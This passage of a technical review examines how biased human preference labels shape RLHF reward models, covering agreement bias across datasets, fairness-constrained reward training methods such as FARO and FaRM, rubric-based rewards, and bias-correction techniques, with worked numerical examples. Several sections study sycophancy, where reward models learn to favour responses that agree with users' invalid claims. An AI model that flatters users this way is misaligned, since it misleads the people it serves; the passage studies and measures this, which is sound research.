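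Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.36, which is enough to double the odds of the agreeable response at a KL weight of 0.5. But much of this preference is legitimate, since a response should agree with a valid claim.

The last row is a better test. In HH-RLHF, the lean toward agreement nearly disappeared for invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment it reversed, as it should. In Chatbot Arena it grew, so voters favored agreement most strongly in one of the cases where it was least appropriate. As the claim's stakes went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

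Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to what each project asked people to do. HH-RLHF workers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request, Chatbot Arena visitors voted for whichever response they liked, and Community Alignment annotators consulted their own values. This explanation is plausible, but the projects also differed in their prompts, people and models. Several of the researchers had helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that did best. The validity ratings also come from an AI grader, although its ratings of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of human reviewers in 92% of 299 test cases.

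### Working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Their paper includes no measurements of raters and relies mainly on reports about content moderators, who view large amounts of violent material with little support. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

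Their example of a preference that shifts from 0.50 to 0.53 is therefore a calculation and not a finding. A fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, who choose comfort 65% of the time, and the rest split evenly:

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53.

The share would also be 0.53 if 6% of raters always chose comfort and the rest split evenly, or if nobody was under stress and people liked comfort a little more.

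If a dataset recorded the conditions under which people worked, the effect in this example would be easy to find, but without that record no number of labels would be enough. With it, about 170 independent labels from each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 65%. If raters were in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the same chance would require about 3,500 labels from each condition.

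Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that their planned study would not settle the matter. It would look for a comforting style in the output of three versions of one public language model, but finding that style would not show what caused it. Their most direct prediction is that raters prefer comfort more strongly the more distressing content they have been exposed to. Testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

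### The theorem's assumptions, one by one

The theorem assumes a much simpler bias than any of these.

| Assumption | Evidence from preference data | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels all go in one direction | Annotators lean toward agreement and lists on average, but careless raters err both ways, and DICES dropped 19 of its 123 raters for poor work | Unknown, because nobody has counted the errors in each direction |
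| The error rate doesn't depend on the case | The lean toward agreement varies with the validity of the claim, its subject and the stakes | No, if the lean reflects errors |
| Only one known group is affected, and the other group's labels are clean | The leans appear in the pooled labels of whole datasets, and no study has identified a clean group | Not established for any group |
| The best classifier accepts the same share of each group | Judgments differ by education, age and politics, and the share choosing Llama's default response ranges from 35% to 61% between countries | Doubtful |
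| Whether a pair is missing depends only on its group and on which response should have won | Most sets of responses contain no traditional option, whichever response people would have preferred | Possibly, but few informative pairs remain |

Error rates that vary by case are the best documented of these problems, and they can do real damage. In the original Swahili example, raters wrongly picked the refusal in 40% of the remaining pairs where the answer should have won, for harmless and risky prompts alike. Suppose the rate is instead 50% for harmless prompts and 10% for risky ones, with everything else unchanged. The recorded labels then favor the answer in 360 harmless pairs and 108 risky ones. The best reward model scores the answer higher in 360 of these 468 pairs, or 77%, compared with 86% in English. Without the equal opportunity constraint, the reward model would favor refusals for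 all Swahili prompts, including the harmless ones. With it, training closes the gap with English by also favoring the answer for 38% of the risky Swahili prompts. The constraint therefore stops the model from favoring refusals of harmless requests, but it also encourages answers to some risky ones.

### Labels that someone can check

To measure ν, a developer needs to know which response should have won, and ordinary preference data don't record that. Expert labels are one substitute. In DICES, a trust and safety expert also judged each of the 350 conversations, and the researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. Since every rater saw every conversation, anyone can calculate how often each ethnic group called an unsafe conversation safe or a safe one unsafe. If the expert was right, these rates estimate each group's errors in both directions. But they cover only single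 conversations and one idea of safety, so they don't show how the same people would compare two helpful responses.

If annotators' usual work included some pairs in which one response is demonstrably wrong, a developer could measure their error rates without relying on an expert's opinion. Telling an error rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 350 pairs of each kind. Testing whether errors depend on both the direction and the difficulty of the case would take about 1,400 pairs from each group of annotators, which is small compared with the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment.

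As in the audit described earlier, the developer also needs expert labels for pairs that annotators skipped. Even with those labels, the results may not apply to questions without checkable answers. An annotator who reliably catches a false statement about Australia's capital may still side with a user who is wrong in a quarrel with a friend.

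## Reward models trained under fairness constraints

Since 2025, researchers have built several kinds of reward models with fairness constraints or penalties. They have mostly checked whether these models treat groups more evenly, which a model can do without becoming more accurate. A direct test of whether a fairness constraint corrects for biased feedback would train one reward model with the constraint and one without it on preference pairs with a known bias, then score both on the correct labels.

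### Adding a constraint to the loss

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the constrained training that Blum and Stangl studied. Its method, FARO, treats each preference pair as a yes-or-no question of whether the reward model scores the annotator's preferred response above the other one. Each pair also has a sensitive attribute of the user or of people mentioned in the prompt, such as gender, which should not affect the outcome. The reward model can take this attribute as an input, infer it from the prompt or ignore it.

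The constraints apply to the model's confidence in the recorded label, which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives it.

| FARO's name for the constraint | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average confidence |
| Equalized odds | Average confidence when the model's ranking matches the label, and average confidence when it doesn't |
| Counterfactual fairness | Average confidence among pairs that share another attribute, such as age, which is allowed to matter |

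(Counterfactual fairness usually asks whether a decision would change if the same person belonged to another group. FARO's version compares different people.)

Choi and colleagues use confidence instead of a count of correct rankings because confidence changes smoothly as the model is adjusted. The count changes only when two scores cross, so most small adjustments leave it unchanged and give no information about how to improve the model. The gap in confidence can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings, although they claim it never is. If confidence is 51% on every pair in one group and 49% on every pair in another, the gap in confidence is 2 percentage points, but the gap in correct rankings is 100 points because the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

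Comparing every pair of groups takes a lot of computation as the number of groups grows. Three genders combined with three kinds of employment make nine groups and 36 pairs. FARO instead compares eight of the groups with the ninth, called the anchor. If each stays within 5 points of the anchor, no two groups can differ by more than 10. Using a group as the anchor only saves computation and gives FARO no information about whether that group's labels are reliable.

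To enforce the constraints, FARO uses the Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each violation. The penalties start at zero. In each round, FARO trains a reward model from a random starting point, measures the violations, and raises the penalties on the constraints that the model violates, up to a cap R. After T rounds, it averages the parameters of all the reward models. The algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues is similar, but it averages the classifiers' decisions rather than their parameters.

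### What FARO equalizes

Ordinary equalized odds compares groups among examples with the same recorded label. FARO always lists the preferred response first, so every pair would have the same label. Choi and colleagues therefore condition on the reward model's own ranking instead, and their proofs use no other label for preference pairs. The constraint requires the model's confidence to be equal across groups when it agrees with the annotators, and also when it disagrees. It doesn't limit how often the model disagrees, so a model that matches 90% of one group's labels and 10% of another's can satisfy it.

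FARO's demographic parity depends on how often the model agrees with the labels, which is a problem if one group's labels are biased. In the example of English and Swahili prompts, the Swahili raters tend to prefer refusals. The table compares the best reward model with one fitted to the biased labels.

| | Average confidence | When the ranking matches the label | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
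| English, best reward model | 68% | 80% | 20% |
| Swahili, best reward model | 59% | 80% | 20% |
| Swahili, fitted to the biased labels | 65% | 75% | 40% |

By FARO's measure of demographic parity, the biased Swahili scores are fairer than the correct ones, because they are 3 points from the English average instead of 9. With a tolerance of 5 points, the constraint would allow the biased reward model and exclude the best one.

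FARO's equalized odds constraint allows the best reward model and excludes the biased one in the table, but it also allows a model that gives every Swahili refusal an 80% chance of beating the answer. Training would still select that model over the best one, because its average loss on the recorded Swahili pairs is lower (0.63 versus 0.71).

A developer could keep FARO's training method and change the constraint. As in the earlier sections, the developer would fix answers as the response type and look only at pairs labeled in favor of the answer. The new constraint would require the reward model's average probability that the answer wins in these pairs to be the same in both languages. This is equal opportunity with probabilities in place of rankings. The best reward model satisfies it, with an average of 71% in each language. The next table shows what training on the biased labels under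 this constraint would produce for harmless prompts. The last two columns assume a KL weight of 0.5 and a starting model that answers half of the prompts.

| Training | Lead of the answer, Swahili | Lead of the answer, English | Swahili prompts answered | English prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.20 | +1.39 | 40% | 94% |
| Equal opportunity on rankings | just above 0 | +1.39 | 50% | 94% |
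| Equal opportunity on probabilities | +1.09 | +1.04 | 90% | 89% |
| Careful labels, no constraint | +1.39 | +1.39 | 94% | 94% |

A constraint on rankings is satisfied as soon as the Swahili answer scores slightly higher than the refusal. A constraint on probabilities is satisfied only when the two languages' averages match, so it also restores most of the answer's lead. This makes the results somewhat worse for English speakers, because training moves the two languages toward each other. The calculation assumes that the bias follows the recovery theorem's pattern, and Choi and colleagues did not test a constraint of this kind. But it suggests that soft constraints, which FARO uses for convenience, could solve a problem that constraints on rankings do not.

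### What the guarantees cover

Choi and colleagues offer what they call a fairness certificate. With probability 1 − δ, the disparity that remains after training is supposed to be at most

ρ + constant × R/√T + constant × √(log(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of pairs from the smallest group. (This leaves out logarithmic factors, and a developer who tolerates some disparity has to add the tolerance.) The error ρ arises because each round of training stops a little short of the minimum. The middle term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The last term comes from limited data, and it takes four times as many pairs from the smallest group to halve it. Extra computing can't replace those pairs.

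The certificate concerns confidence in the recorded labels, so it doesn't guarantee that the reward model recovers what people really prefer. Like any comparison between groups, it also cannot detect a bias that all the groups share.

The bound also can't be right as stated. If R is zero, the penalties stay at zero and FARO becomes ordinary training. The middle term vanishes too, so the bound would guarantee near-equality for a reward model trained without any constraint. A correct bound needs a term that grows as R shrinks, because small penalties can't enforce the constraints. The proof also assumes convexity, which ensures that averaging the parameters from different rounds does no harm. Neural networks are not convex, and averaging networks that started from different random points can produce a useless one.

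According to another theorem, a language model trained on FARO's scores is at most slightly less fair than one trained on ordinary scores, given the same starting model and KL weight. Choi and colleagues describe this as proof that fairness transfers from the reward model to the language model, but even if the theorem held, the two language models could be equally unfair.

The proof of this theorem has a gap. It concludes that a smaller disparity in the reward model must produce a smaller disparity in the language model, because larger leads in score produce larger differences in behavior. The Swahili example contradicts that step. By FARO's measure, the biased reward model has a disparity of 3 points, compared with 9 for the best reward model. But the language model trained on the biased reward model answers 94% of harmless English prompts and only 40% of harmless Swahili ones, while the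 one trained on the best reward model answers 94% in both languages.

A further result limits how much training can increase the starting model's unfairness. The limit is √(2 × KL divergence), where the divergence measures how far the language model has drifted from that starting model. The limit is uninformative at a divergence of 0.5, where it equals 1 and allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

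### FARO's results

Choi and colleagues first tested FARO on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a job. Under demographic parity, the gap between groups fell from 0.037 to 0.007, compared with 0.026 for a method that adjusts an ordinary classifier after training. Accuracy rose from 0.877 to 0.889, but the reported uncertainties are ±0.019 and ±0.013, so the gain may be due to chance. The average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell slightly, from 0.115 to 0.105. Under equalized odds, the corresponding gap fell from 0.112 to 0.073, but the uncertainty on the 0.112 is larger than 0.112.

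This experiment used no preference pairs, and nobody added bias to the labels. It shows that the method can reduce a disparity with little loss of agreement with the records, but not that it can recover correct labels from biased ones.

The main experiments used three small language models. For each, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, applying one constraint at a time, and then ran two tests. One was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The reward model scored each option, and the option with the highest score counted as its answer. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A positive bias score on these questions means that when the model chooses something else, its answers tend to follow stereotypes.

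The language model wrote ten responses to each prompt in HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people, and the reward model picked one. A separate classifier then compared the toxicity of the chosen responses with that of responses generated directly.

| Model | Measure | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
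| Gemma-2-2B | Bias, ambiguous BBQ | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| | Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ | 63.9% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| | Toxicity ratio, HolisticBias | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Bias, ambiguous BBQ | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| | Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ | 42.1% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| | Toxicity ratio, HolisticBias | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Bias, ambiguous BBQ | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
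| | Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ | 59.0% | 59.2% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| | Toxicity ratio, HolisticBias | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Bias on the ambiguous questions fell in all nine comparisons. The largest drop was for Gemma. Assuming BBQ's usual scoring formula, when Gemma named a person instead of choosing "unknown", its choice fitted the stereotype about 70% of the time before and 59% after. Accuracy on questions that contain the answer changed by less than 2 points.

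The baseline for BBQ, however, is the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint. The constraint, training on PRISM, and choosing answers by score could each have reduced the bias, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The settings also came from a search for the best combinations of accuracy and fairness on BBQ itself, so the results would probably be worse on new questions.

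The HolisticBias baseline is harder to interpret. If the original model's responses had gone straight to the toxicity classifier, the ratio should be close to 1, as it is for Phi-3. Gemma's ratio of 0.712 suggests that something had already selected the less toxic responses, but the paper doesn't explain what. If it was an ordinary reward model, Gemma's further drop to 0.193 would be good evidence that the constraint helped. Even then, lower toxicity wouldn't show that groups were treated more equally, because a reward model could make responses about everyone less toxic and leave the differences between groups in place.

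BBQ's correct answers don't depend on PRISM's annotators, so its accuracy figures are a check against unbiased labels. The check is limited because the questions test reliance on stereotypes, which is only a small part of what a reward model learns from preferences. Phi-3's gain of up to 4.4 points is encouraging, but Gemma became slightly less accurate under every constraint.

### Reward models agree with some groups more than others

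FARO's demographic parity constraint assumes that unequal agreement with annotators from different demographic groups is a fault. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) measured this inequality in nine public reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, by calculating how often each ranked pairs of responses the way PRISM's participants did. Depending on the model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 8–16 percentage points for religion, 3–8 points for location and 1–6 points for gender.

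Some of this is noise, because the difference between the highest and lowest group tends to be large when some groups are tiny. PRISM includes three Sikhs, who contributed 52 interactions. Even 100 independent comparisons would leave a standard error of almost 5 percentage points on a group's agreement rate, and several comparisons by the same person are not independent. The evidence is stronger for location, where most groups are larger and Li and colleagues found highly significant gaps in eight of the nine models.

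Even a real gap in agreement between groups doesn't show that a reward model is at fault. In the running example, even the best reward model agrees with fewer of the Swahili labels, because they contain more mistakes. Any single reward model will also have low agreement with a group whose members disagree with each other. Li and colleagues recognize that accuracy and equality can conflict when groups want different things, and that developers rarely know an annotator's group.

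They also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions in at most 50 words as if it belonged to a particular group, then scored the answers with a reward model to test how it rates different groups' opinions. The average score was −6.3 for non-religious answers, −7.1 for Muslim ones and −7.2 for Buddhist ones. The differences may reflect how well GPT-4o imitates each group as well as how the reward model treats that group's views.

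### Training for more even scores

To repair the disparities, Li and colleagues fine-tune an existing reward model on pairs of these imitated answers. Their method, FaRM, minimizes

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)².

A model that gives every response the same score would be perfect when λ is zero, and the original model would be perfect when λ is one. Li and colleagues tried several values in between and reported the version that performed best on the test data.

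| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement between groups | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared difference in scores | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Reward benchmark: chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Reward benchmark: hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Reward benchmark: safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
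| Reward benchmark: reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The baseline is the same reward model before the repair, so the changes do come from FaRM. The Llama model's average error rate across the four benchmark categories nearly doubled, from 9% to 18%, though Li and colleagues call the loss of quality slight. Some of the improvement in fairness may also come from lower quality. A reward model that scores at random agrees with every group half of the time, so any move toward random scoring narrows the gaps between groups. Shrinking all the Llama model's scores by about 60% would reduce the squared difference as much as FaRM did, without changing any rankings. Lower quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for some groups that had been badly served.

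FaRM doesn't use preference labels, so it can't distinguish a bias from a justified difference. Equal scores may be a reasonable goal for opposing views on gambling laws. But equal scores would also mean rewarding a response that agrees with the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia as much as one that corrects the mistake.

*Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, a 2025 proposal from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, would remove any statistical link between a reward model's scores and a sensitive category by minimizing their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In this kind of adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict the category from the score, while the reward model is trained to prevent it from doing so. The proposal would also give the language model a bonus for exploring unfamiliar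 responses during reinforcement learning.

It reports almost no bias on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests for stereotypes, and smaller disparities on HH-RLHF after reinforcement learning. It also reports better fairness across 19 categories of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments. These results all measure disparity, so they don't show whether the scores came closer to unbiased preferences.

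A reward model can be severely biased even if its scores have zero mutual information with the language of the prompt. Suppose every prompt has one answer and one refusal. In English, the reward model gives the answer a score of 1 and the refusal 0, and in Swahili it does the reverse. Half of the scores in each language are then 1 and half are 0, so knowing a score doesn't help predict the language, and the second model would not detect the bias.

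### A penalty that names no bias

FaRM and the mutual-information method both need a developer to name the groups or categories. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, try to do without this. They borrow from the theory of resource allocation, which studies how to divide something useful among many recipients. Here the recipients are preference pairs, and each one's share is the lead of the preferred response over the rejected one. With leads a₁ to aₙ, one version of their fairness measure is

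F = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²).

F reaches its maximum, n, when all the leads are equal. Ouyang and colleagues either subtract a multiple of F from the ordinary loss or multiply the loss by F^γ. Because the ordinary loss is positive, multiplication favors even leads only if γ is negative. They hope that a reward model with even leads will not favor long responses, or one category of prompt, over others.

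But F contains no information about the direction of a bias. In the Sydney example, 60 of 100 biased labels favor agreement with the user. If agreement leads by d, the recorded winner leads by d in 60 pairs and by −d in 40. F is (20d)² / (100d²) = 4, whatever the size or sign of d, so the penalty has no effect and training still gives agreement its lead of 0.41. In the Swahili example, the penalty even favors the wrong model, because F is 35% of its maximum for the reward model fitted to the biased labels and 30% for the best one.

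Equal leads are also a strange goal under the Bradley–Terry model, where a lead is supposed to reflect the share of people who prefer the leading response. If 90% of people prefer the leading response on one prompt and 55% do on another, the leads should differ.

Ouyang and colleagues motivate their method partly by noting that an ordinary reward model scored responses from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data higher than those from its harmlessness data. This can matter if developers pool responses to different prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. In standard RLHF, though, only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter. The penalty also depends only on these differences, so it can't directly control overall score levels.

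Unlike Choi and colleagues, they compare their reward models with an ordinary one trained on the same data. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the ordinary model was right 73.8% of the time and the two fair versions were right 73.6% and 74.0% of the time. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the figures were 78.1%, 78.4% and 77.5%, in the same order. The penalties therefore did little harm to accuracy, but the HH-RLHF test labels come from the same source as the training data and would share any bias.

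The penalties helped more when Ouyang and colleagues added them to direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 16.7% to 20.5% with one version and 21.1% with the other. For a Qwen 2.5 model, it rose from 18.9% to 21.1% and 19.7%. An existing method that only corrects for length reached 20.9% and 20.0% on the two models, so much of the benefit may come from shorter responses. On CrowS-Pairs, the fair reward models also showed smaller differences between more and less stereotypical sentences. These results suggest that keeping leads even can be a useful form of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, but they don't show that the method corrects a systematic bias.

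### Limiting what biased labels can teach

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, restrict the reward model itself. They used an AI system to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and kept 89 of them for the experiments. A language model grades each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. They estimated the weights from rankings of responses, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. AI systems given the constitution produced the rankings, without human annotators.

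Separate weights let a developer see some biases directly. When the rankings came from Gemma 3, sycophancy had a positive weight in the fitted reward, although the constitution includes an instruction to avoid it. The weight was near zero with Qwen3's rankings and negative with those from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

The grader checks for sycophancy by comparing a response with a new one generated from the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the original response's verdict is closer to what the user wanted to hear, it counts as sycophantic, however well argued it is. Gaebler and colleagues then added equal penalties for shifting toward the user's opinion and away from it, so that training wouldn't just produce a model that disagrees with users.

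For each prompt, the researchers chose the existing response with the highest reward, trained the language model to imitate it, and asked the trained model to rate pieces of writing that the user claimed to like or dislike. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between ratings in the two cases for all three language models. The effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which the training data didn't include. The ratings still depended somewhat on the user's opinion, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

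Gaebler and colleagues also tried constraining the signs of the weights, so that desirable items could not have negative weights and undesirable items could not have positive ones. Like Blum and Stangl's method, this requires the developer to know the direction of a bias but not its size. The constraint is weaker than a penalty. If the labels consistently favor sycophancy, the best permitted weight will usually be zero, which removes the direct reward for sycophancy without discouraging it. The model can still reward sycophancy indirectly, through positive weights on items that tend to accompany it, such as warmth.

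The gender experiment is the closest to a direct test, because the researchers injected a known bias into preference labels. For each person, the language model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Each case appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Whenever the original label went against the stereotype, the researchers flipped it with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1. They then fitted rubric rewards and five neural reward models to the labels and trained language models on the responses that each reward model chose.

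As q rose, language models trained with the neural reward models followed the stereotype much more often, including when recommending films, which was not part of the training. With the rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little, with or without sign constraints on the weights. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits. A reward model that uses this rubric can therefore barely express the bias, however many labels contain it.

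The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of rubrics. The neural reward models were fine-tuned only on job recommendations, so at q = 1 every label in their training data matched the stereotype. The rubric rewards were fitted to 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. Most of those rankings involve several choices, so the job labels make up about 6% of all the choices. Training the neural models on the same mixture would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric and how much from diluting the biased labels.

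The outcome measure also doesn't distinguish a model that ignores the name from one that recommends jobs at random, because both follow the stereotype half of the time. Gaebler and colleagues found no consistent decline in general knowledge or instruction following as q rose, but they didn't measure whether the recommended job suited the person.

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), does compare decisions with labels free of the added bias. It trains admissions models on labels that give men an artificial advantage. At every level of male advantage, models given only rubric scores admitted more gender-balanced and higher-quality classes than models given the full text of the applications, the text with signs of gender removed, or the text and the rubric together. This is good evidence that restricting a model's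 inputs can help it get closer to the truth. However, the task was classification, as in most of the experiments on fairness constraints, and the method used no constraint between groups.

### A test that nobody has run

With a small change, the job recommendations could provide the missing test of recovery. Each case appears with both a woman's and a man's name and is otherwise identical, so if gender is irrelevant, p and η are equal by design. Researchers could keep the men's labels and flip some of the women's from the male-dominated job to the female-dominated one. They could then train a neural reward model with and without the equal opportunity constraint, counting a recommendation of the male-dominated job as a positive, and score both versions on the original labels.

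Half of the cases would have women's names, so r is 0.5. If η is 0.2 and no labels are missing, the recovery theorem predicts the constraint will work as long as ν is below 0.75. Ordinary training should start to favor the female-dominated job for every woman once ν passes 0.375, because flipped labels then outnumber correct ones among women better suited to the other job.

Gaebler and colleagues have released their data, but the 200 cases they used to fit reward models are probably too few. Between 52% and 58% of the original preferences fit the stereotype, so researchers would also need to correct this skew before treating the labels as ground truth.

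## Methods that rely on other knowledge about the bias

A fairness constraint avoids estimating the bias by assuming that the groups are equal in some way. Other methods make different assumptions, such as that wrong labels are rare or that the developer can trust a few labels. They have to assume something, because comparisons alone can't reveal a bias that every annotator shares. The example of English and Swahili prompts helps show what each assumption achieves. With careful labels, the answer leads the refusal by 1.39 on harmless prompts and trails it by 1.39 on risky ones. With the Swahili raters' labels, the answer trails by 0.20 on harmless prompts and by 2.26 on risky ones.

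### Estimating the gap between groups

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, keep the assumption of equal groups but estimate the bias instead of imposing a constraint. They consider a lender who funds one applicant in each round. The lender chooses among several types of applicant, such as young women or older men, and immediately sees a reward, such as the down payment. For one group, this reward is biased:

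observed reward = true reward + group's bias + random noise.

The true reward and the bias are both linear functions of the applicant's features. The lender cares about the true reward, such as the eventual repayment, but may not learn it for years. If both groups have the same average true reward, any gap between their average observed rewards is bias, and the lender can remove it:

corrected reward = estimated reward of the applicant's type − average of its group + average of the other group.

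In round t, the algorithm picks an applicant at random with probability 1/t^(1/3) and otherwise picks the one whose corrected reward could plausibly be highest. According to the paper's theorem, the total true reward lost over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best applicant, grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

This isn't always true of the algorithm as published. Suppose group B has two types of applicant with true rewards of 6 and 2, group A has two with 5 and 3, and the bias lowers group B's observed rewards by 3. Both true averages are 4 and group B's observed average is 1, so the right correction is 3. But the algorithm calculates each group's average from everyone it has chosen so far, and it mostly chooses the best type in each group. Group B's average drifts toward 3 and group A's toward 5, and the correction shrinks to 2. The type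 worth 6 then looks no better than the type worth 5, and the algorithm chooses the worse one in about a third of rounds. Calculating the averages only from the random rounds would fix this.

In simulations with ten types of applicant, five from each group, the algorithm chose the disadvantaged group about half the time. It lost about as much true reward as an ordinary algorithm lost on the biased measure. Schumann and colleagues also tested a simple form of demographic parity, which picks a group at random and then the best applicant within it. This method lost much more, partly because it considers only five applicants per round. If rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten would average 0.91 and the best of five 0.83.

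The same idea works fairly well on the Swahili example. The answer's average lead over all the prompts sent to the raters is 0.28 in English and −1.02 in Swahili. If the developer assumes that the true averages are equal, the gap of 1.30 is bias. Adding it to the Swahili leads gives 1.10 on harmless prompts and −0.96 on risky ones. At a KL weight of 0.5, a model that starts by answering half the prompts would then answer 90% of the harmless Swahili prompts and 13% of the risky ones, compared with 94% and 6% in English. With equal opportunity on rankings, the model would answer only 50% of the harmless Swahili prompts, because that method doesn't restore the size of the lead.

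The correction isn't exact because wrong labels lower the answer's lead by different amounts, 1.30 on harmless prompts and 0.58 on risky ones. If the bias instead makes pairs that favor the answer go missing more often, the odds of the answer change by the factor β₊/β₋ on every prompt, so every lead moves by the same amount, log(β₊/β₋), which is −0.29 here. An estimated gap can therefore correct under-representation bias exactly, as long as the true averages are equal.

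There is also some evidence from ranking that fairness between groups can improve accuracy. *Fair Pairs* (2024) compared methods for recovering a ranking from pairwise comparisons, using synthetic and real data. Fairness-Aware PageRank, an algorithm designed for a different task, reduced bias and made the recovered ranking more accurate.

### A separate bias for each annotator

Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator a tilt toward a visible attribute, a model that comes from research on ranking people or objects when the evaluators favor some groups. Let d be 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. Annotator k, whose tilt is b_k, then prefers A to B with probability

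σ(s(A) − s(B) + b_k[d(A) − d(B)]).

One method fits each annotator's tilt together with the language model, using direct preference optimization. As an earlier section explained, the comparisons don't determine the average tilt, which matters most. A tilt that all annotators share depends only on the response, so a reward model can learn it as if it were quality. Without data on which annotator gave each label, a model can't represent the differences between annotators.

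In practice, where the shared tilt goes depends on the starting point and the speed of learning. Ferrara and colleagues start with all tilts at zero and the language model unchanged. Training then assigns most of the shared tilt to the tilt parameters, and the language model roughly keeps its original rate of the attribute. With m annotators, the average tilt moves m times more slowly when each annotator has a fully separate parameter than when one parameter is included for the shared part, although both versions can fit the labels equally well.

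To test the method, they ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators favored women's names and names common among Black Americans, with an average tilt of about 1 for each attribute. The table shows how often the trained models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters used these names.

| | Women's names, 0.5B | Black-coded names, 0.5B | Women's names, 8B | Black-coded names, 8B |
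|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 52% | 47% | 52% |
| Ordinary training | 96% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| One tilt for all annotators | 55% | 61% | 49% | 56% |
| Shared tilt plus individual differences | 54% | 60% | 49% | 55% |
| Extra weight on the worst-fitting group | 93% | 94% | 95% | 90% |

Knowing who gave each label made almost no difference, so the correction doesn't depend on differences between annotators. It does require that the starting model already produce the attribute at the right rate. This was true here by design, because the names had nothing to do with quality and the starting model used them about equally.

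Nobody knows the right rate for response length with real annotators. Ordinary training on MultiPref lengthened the smaller model's responses from 289 tokens to 385, while the two versions of the tilt method kept them to 341 and 335. Ferrara and colleagues also checked whether the trained model predicts people's choices better when the responses differ in length. Ordinary training produced an advantage of 13 percentage points on such pairs, and the correction reduced it to 2 points or less. They interpret this reduction as removing the bias, but a correct model could also have a 13-point advantage if longer responses are often better.

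The developer has to name the attribute. When the researchers declared only one of the two attributes in the signatures, the model kept the bias toward the other and part of the bias toward the declared one.

### Assuming that wrong labels are rare

An older method, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, requires neither groups nor attributes. It assumes that only a few labels are wrong and gives each pair its own offset, δ, to explain a surprising label. For a pair whose preferred response leads by z, the loss is

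−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|,

where λ is the price of an offset. The best offset is log(1/λ − 1) − z, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.1, for example, a pair gets an offset whenever its preferred response leads by less than 2.2. The offset limits how strongly the pair can pull on the scores. In ordinary training the pull can approach 1, but here it never exceeds λ.

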